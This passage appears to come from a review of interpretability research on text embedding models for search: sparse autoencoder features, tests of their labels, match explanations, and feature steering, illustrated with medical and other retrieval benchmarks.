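Bouchacourt and Brison compare the sparse codes themselves, and train them both to rebuild the vectors and to match questions with relevant documents. For BGE with 64 active entries, nDCG@10 rose from 53.1 to 57.1 on new questions from the training benchmark. It fell on all five other medical datasets, for instance from 38.2 to 31.9 on questions about nutrition. The gain came from the extra training, since a version with the same training but no sparsity reached 61.9.

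The results for *Latent Terms* look better. The method adds up each feature's activations over all the tokens in a text and scores the totals with the BM25 formula, treating features as words. For both encoders that normally produce one vector per text, this matched or beat the original search, and did much better on LIMIT, although the SAE wasn't trained on search data. These results suggest that the token vectors contain useful details that pooling discards. But the scores in the bank's existing index come from the pooled vectors, so the features don't explain them.

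### Checking the labels

O'Neill and colleagues had a language model use each feature's label to predict which new abstracts would activate the feature. The median correlation between predicted and actual activation was 0.85 to 0.98 for astrophysics and 0.65 to 0.71 for computer science, although each feature was tested on only six abstracts. Correlations were lower for the medical labels, averaging 0.44 on the training benchmark and 0.23 to 0.33 on the other datasets. Bouchacourt and Brison also asked five medical experts to make these predictions, and their averaged answers were right for 27 of 30 passages. But these features came from the 60 with the best automatic scores, so the result is weak evidence about a typical feature.

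Park and colleagues asked people to identify a passage among ten using only its feature labels and activations. Participants chose correctly 94% of the time, but the other nine passages were random, which made the task easier.

Some features respond to a word rather than a concept. One of Shin and Kim's features is active for the football club Ajax, a ship called Ajax and the hero of Greek myth. A customer who saw only the feature's label might reasonably conclude that two texts were about the same thing when they just shared a name.

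### Explaining a match through shared features

To explain a match, researchers usually multiply each feature's activation in the query by its activation in the document. Bouchacourt and Brison give the example of a user who asks how kidney stones affect quality of life. Passage A, which answers the question, came first in the results. Passage B, which doesn't, came sixth. These are the four features that separate the passages most:

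| Feature | Query | Passage A | Passage B | Query × A | Query × B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| quality of life | 0.581 | 0.514 | 0.317 | 0.299 | 0.184 |
| kidney stones | 0.502 | 0.486 | 0.340 | 0.244 | 0.171 |
| kidney disease | 0.255 | 0.078 | 0.270 | 0.020 | 0.069 |
| pandemic impact | 0.226 | 0.139 | 0.000 | 0.031 | 0.000 |

These features account for about three quarters of each passage's score. Passage A leads mainly because it is more strongly about quality of life. The question is not about a pandemic, so the last label is probably too narrow, and its feature may respond to the impact of health problems in general.

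The same method can help diagnose a failed search. Another user asked which laboratory tests newborns need while taking retinoids, a type of drug. A passage about acne patients ranked fourth because it mentioned laboratories, retinoids and surveillance. The passage with the answer ranked 23rd. A feature for infant health favoured it, but the features for the other three topics outweighed that one.

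These explanations are exact for the score that Bouchacourt and Brison calculate from sparse codes, but not for BGE's original score. The dot product of two rebuilt vectors also includes a term for every pair of different features, because their directions aren't perpendicular. If two texts have the same 32 active features, the dot product has 32 terms for shared features and 992 for pairs of different features. Shin and Kim's directions have an average similarity of 0.04, so with equal activations the 992 terms could add up to about 40, compared with 32 for the shared features. A list of shared features can therefore miss much of the original score.

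Park and colleagues tested whether such lists help people predict the original model's behaviour. They showed people a query, two passages and the labelled features of all three, and asked which passage SimLM had ranked higher. People were right at least 90% of the time. In the most informative version, SimLM had put a passage not marked as correct in its top 1,000 and left out the one marked as correct. People got 92% of these cases right, although choosing the passage marked as correct would always have been wrong. The published results include no comparison group without the labels, so it is unclear how much the labels helped.

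Cai and colleagues argue that an ordinary SAE often finds only vague connections between texts. For a question about Marx's theory of profit and a passage on surplus value, the shared features it found were "Detailed explanations of concepts" and a general feature for economic theory. They therefore trained small networks that take a document's vector and predict the vectors of a summary, a statement of purpose and a set of questions and answers about the document. Applying an SAE to these predicted vectors revealed more specific shared features, such as "Surplus value and capitalist profit".

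This feature was inactive when the SAE encoded the document's original vector, so it might describe something the extra networks added. To test this, Cai and colleagues removed the shared features' directions from the original vector. The similarity fell on all seven datasets, and on average it fell more than when they removed an equal number of an ordinary SAE's shared features. Some decrease is unsurprising because they had chosen features that were active in the query. The larger decrease is better evidence that the new features matter, but it applies to sets of features rather than individual labels.

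### Steering a search

If a feature is a real part of how a model represents texts, changing it should change the search results in a predictable way. Shin and Kim searched for sentences similar to one about updated safety guidelines for operators of heavy machinery. When they set the query's "Industrial Safety" feature to zero, the top result dropped to ninth place and sentences about regulations rose. A bank could let customers exclude a subject this way without retraining the encoder. But the edited query is also a rebuilt vector, so unless the original search used one too, some of the change may come from reconstruction error.

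Researchers running larger tests need to choose the features carefully. Bouchacourt and Brison criticise an earlier steering experiment by Kang and colleagues for using the correct documents both to select the features and to measure the improvement. The experiment shows that the features contain information about relevance, but not that anyone could find the right features without already knowing which documents are correct.

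Cai and colleagues avoid this problem by selecting features on 30% of the queries and testing them on the rest. Weakening the selected features made search worse on most of the seven datasets, and strengthening them maintained or improved it. Strengthening other features made search worse. The exception was a collection of tweets, perhaps because their subjects vary too much for one set of features to suit them.

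### What remains unexplained

Feature labels describe what a vector contains, but not how the encoder put it there. The passage that answers the question about kidney stones uses the medical term "urolithiasis" and also mentions "stone episodes". Its kidney-stones feature is active, but this doesn't show whether the encoder has learned to link the medical term to kidney stones or only responded to the word "stone". The difference matters for new texts that use only the medical term, because an encoder that hasn't learned the link would miss them. Attribution could show which of the two words mattered more in this passage, but not the intermediate steps. Möller and colleagues acknowledge that their method shows which pairs are relevant but not why.

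Answering that question would take a circuit-level study, like the ones that traced modular addition or the step from Dallas to Texas. None of the studies above traces a circuit in an embedding model, and the survey by Opitz and colleagues doesn't describe one either, though one may exist. The closest work in the survey found that certain regions of an embedding hold particular kinds of grammatical and semantic information, but this doesn't show how the encoder computes that information.

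There is some evidence that the features carry over to new texts. Bouchacourt and Brison's labels came from one medical collection but predicted activations in five others better than chance. Search also tended to work better on the collections where the labels were more accurate, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.94. But each correlation is based on only five collections, and some collections may be easier for both search and labelling.
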